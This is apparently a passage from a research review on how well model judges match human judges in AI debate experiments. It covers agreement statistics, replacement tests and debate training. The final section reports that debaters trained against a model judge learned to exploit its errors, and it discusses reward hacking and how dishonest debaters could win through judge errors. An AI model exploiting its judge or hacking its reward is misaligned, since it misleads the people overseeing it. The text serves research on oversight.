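The paper also doesn't make clear which model the agreement figures describe. All the persona judges were GPT-4o, but Rahman and colleagues tested both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary instructions. In debate, both were about 70% accurate, so if errors are independent, the expected agreement is 58% for either. In consultancy, Qwen was only about 52% accurate, which gives an expected agreement of 50%, close to the observed 52.2%. If that figure does come from Qwen, the increase to 64.7% combines the effect of the persona with a change of model.

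The model and the person may also have read different arguments. The prompts tell the model judge to ask its own questions after each round, which suggests that it judged a new session on the same claim. Some of the disagreement would then come from differences between the transcripts. Showing both judges the same transcript would remove this uncertainty.

This level of agreement limits how much a model can help to estimate human accuracy. A team could have people judge a sample of cases and have a model judge the same sample and thousands of others. If the model found the sample unusually easy, the team would adjust the human average downwards. With the best adjustment, the share of human verdicts this saves is at most $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human being right and the model being right:

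$$\rho = \frac{a - a_0}{2\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)\,p_m(1-p_m)}}$$

If both judges are 70% accurate and agree 67.9% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.24, and the team would still need about 94 human verdicts for every 100 it would have needed without the model.

### Attempts to make models judge more like people

The most direct method is to train a model on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this with GPT-4-Turbo, using verdicts from two earlier studies. After training, the model was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out examples of both debate and consultancy.

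Neither improvement shows that the model judges as people do. Most of the human verdicts on those debates were correct, so a model can get better at predicting them just by answering more questions correctly. If people are right in 88% of debates, a judge who was always right would agree with them in 88% of debates while sharing none of their mistakes. A better test would look only at the debates that people got wrong and compare how often the model makes the same mistakes before and after training.

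The trained judge also behaved unexpectedly with new consultants. It accepted only 36% of the answers argued for by versions of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained to persuade. The team suspects this is because the consultants in the judge's training data were all people or GPT-4-Turbo. Llama 3 may have argued less well, or its arguments may have been unfamiliar to the judge. People might have been equally sceptical, but there is no way to tell without their verdicts on the new transcripts. A judge trained on human verdicts may therefore need new verdicts whenever the arguing models change.

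Other methods were designed from the start to improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo more accurate by giving it example debates with their correct answers. But when people get a debate wrong, showing the model the correct answer teaches it to disagree with them. To teach it to judge as people do, the examples would have to include the verdicts people actually gave, even the wrong ones.

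The same team trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate human judges' written reasoning, and the model became less accurate. It probably learned how the judges phrase an explanation but not how they weigh the evidence. It is unlikely to have lost accuracy by copying human mistakes, because the judges it imitated were usually right.

Induced beliefs are no more reliable for imitating people. Asking a model what a particular person would decide may produce a better stand-in than asking it to be that person. This approach mostly worked better on ChangeMyView, but researchers would have to test it on debates.

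### Putting a model in one annotator's place

A model judge's rate of agreement with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with one another. In a replacement test, researchers compare the two rates by measuring agreement between pairs of people, then replacing one member of each pair with a model and checking whether agreement falls.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 631 debate speeches. IBM had collected ratings of the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Each speech is about 600 words long and supports one side of a topic, such as the further use of genetic engineering. Fifteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how good each one was as an opening speech for its side.

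The team took every pair of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in ratings more than small ones. They then put a model $m$ in place of each member of the pair in turn:

$$\text{human level} = \overline{\kappa(i,j)} \qquad \text{model level} = \overline{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\kappa(m,j)+\kappa(i,m)\right]}$$

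The bars denote averages over all pairs of annotators $i$ and $j$. Some of the 23 models tested matched the human level, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B exceeded it.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another just by being less erratic. Suppose two people each give the typical verdict 80% of the time and depart from it independently. They agree on 68% of cases, but a model that always gives the typical verdict agrees with each of them on 80%. High agreement with people is therefore evidence that a model follows the average opinion well, but not that several copies of it would disagree with one another as several people do.

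Qwen-72B and the annotators both gave speeches by human experts an average score of about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators did. Other strong models also scored machine-made speeches much lower than people did, so they would have been a poor guide to human scores, although they ranked the different sources in much the same order.

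Which model best stands in for a human judge can depend on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B, but the larger model ranked the speeches more like people did. Sternlicht and colleagues think the smaller model's kappa was higher because its scores were spread more like human scores.

The researchers then used five of the best model judges to rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the speeches of human experts. No people rated the new speeches. The same kind of judge had been up to two points off for some of the older sources, so doing well on the old speeches overall doesn't guarantee that people would agree with it about GPT-4.1. Researchers often check a model judge on one set of arguments and then rely on it for another.

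Yang and colleagues compared model judges with people on two other kinds of material, holding out one annotator at a time. On PandaLM's pairs of responses, the best model had a kappa of 0.753, against 0.920 for people. If chance agreement is about half, the model disagreed on roughly 12% of pairs and people on roughly 4%. On 200 examples from *Judge's Verdict*, which people had graded on a three-level scale, the best model scored 0.620 and people 0.562.

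The model scored below the level of human agreement on PandaLM, where people agreed closely, and above it on *Judge's Verdict*, where they agreed less closely. Exceeding a low level of human agreement is a modest achievement, since it may reflect the annotators' inconsistency more than the model's skill.

Human judgments can be quite inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% between annotators in two well-known preference datasets. To measure consistency without reference answers, they also had judges compare six answers to each question in pairs, showed every pair in both orders, and counted how often the two verdicts contradicted each other. Human verdicts were inconsistent for 33% of pairs on complex tasks, compared with nearly a quarter in difficult cases for the best models, including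 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

Inconsistency limits how well any model can match people. Suppose a person gives their usual verdict on a pair with probability $q$ each time. Two verdicts on the same pair then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If a person who judges the same pair twice gives the same verdict 67% of the time, they give their usual verdict about 79% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the usual verdict would therefore match only about 79% of the person's actual verdicts. This calculation assumes that the inconsistency is random and that there are no ties, although Feng and colleagues allowed ties.

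None of this material consists of verdicts on which side of a debate is right. People probably agree more when a question has a correct answer that the arguments help them find. If errors were independent, two people who are each right in 88% of hidden-story debates would agree on 79% of them, and a model that is right in 76% would agree with each person on 70%. In a replacement test on debates, agreement would have to exceed these baselines.

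Khan and colleagues have verdicts from people and GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcripts, so agreement between person and model can be calculated. Testing whether the model can replace a person also requires verdicts from at least two people per transcript, but their program generated a new transcript for every session. Future experimenters could collect these verdicts with little extra work by reusing transcripts of static debates.

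### Model verdicts as a training signal

During training, the arguing model adapts to its judge, so a model judge standing in for a human soon faces arguments unlike those researchers tested it on. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

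A 2026 paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*, is more encouraging. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the trainers intended. Debate training reduced it compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model, rather than a person, rates the outputs. But Carro and colleagues still regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

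In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that juries with varied members might reduce the risk.

In their summaries, Carro and colleagues do not mention any human judges checking the trained debaters. It is therefore unclear whether training the debaters this way would also make people's judgments more accurate, or whether the arguments that misled the model judge would mislead people too. People also make systematic errors, which a system trained on their verdicts could learn to exploit. If people and models make different errors, a system trained on the verdicts of one may look better or worse when the other judges it.

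Training also tends to rely on the comparisons that are hardest for judges. In reinforcement learning, a judge often has to choose between several outputs of the same model, which may differ very little. Feng and colleagues imitated this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write all six answers to each question. Model judges were about three times as inconsistent on these answers as on answers from six models of widely varying ability. Agreement with people on easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model's labels can replace human labels in training.

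Experiments with fixed debates can't settle this either, even with human judges. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued assigned statements, so the results describe judges' average performance, not their performance against a system that searches for the claims most likely to mislead them.

A direct check would have people judge debates from before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the model judge's accuracy rises and people's doesn't, the improvement is specific to the model. Self-play training on QuALITY raised the model judge's accuracy by four points. Researchers would need about 1,800 verdicts from each stage, or roughly 550 hours of judging, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large in people. Khan and colleagues collected nearly twice as many verdicts for their experiments.
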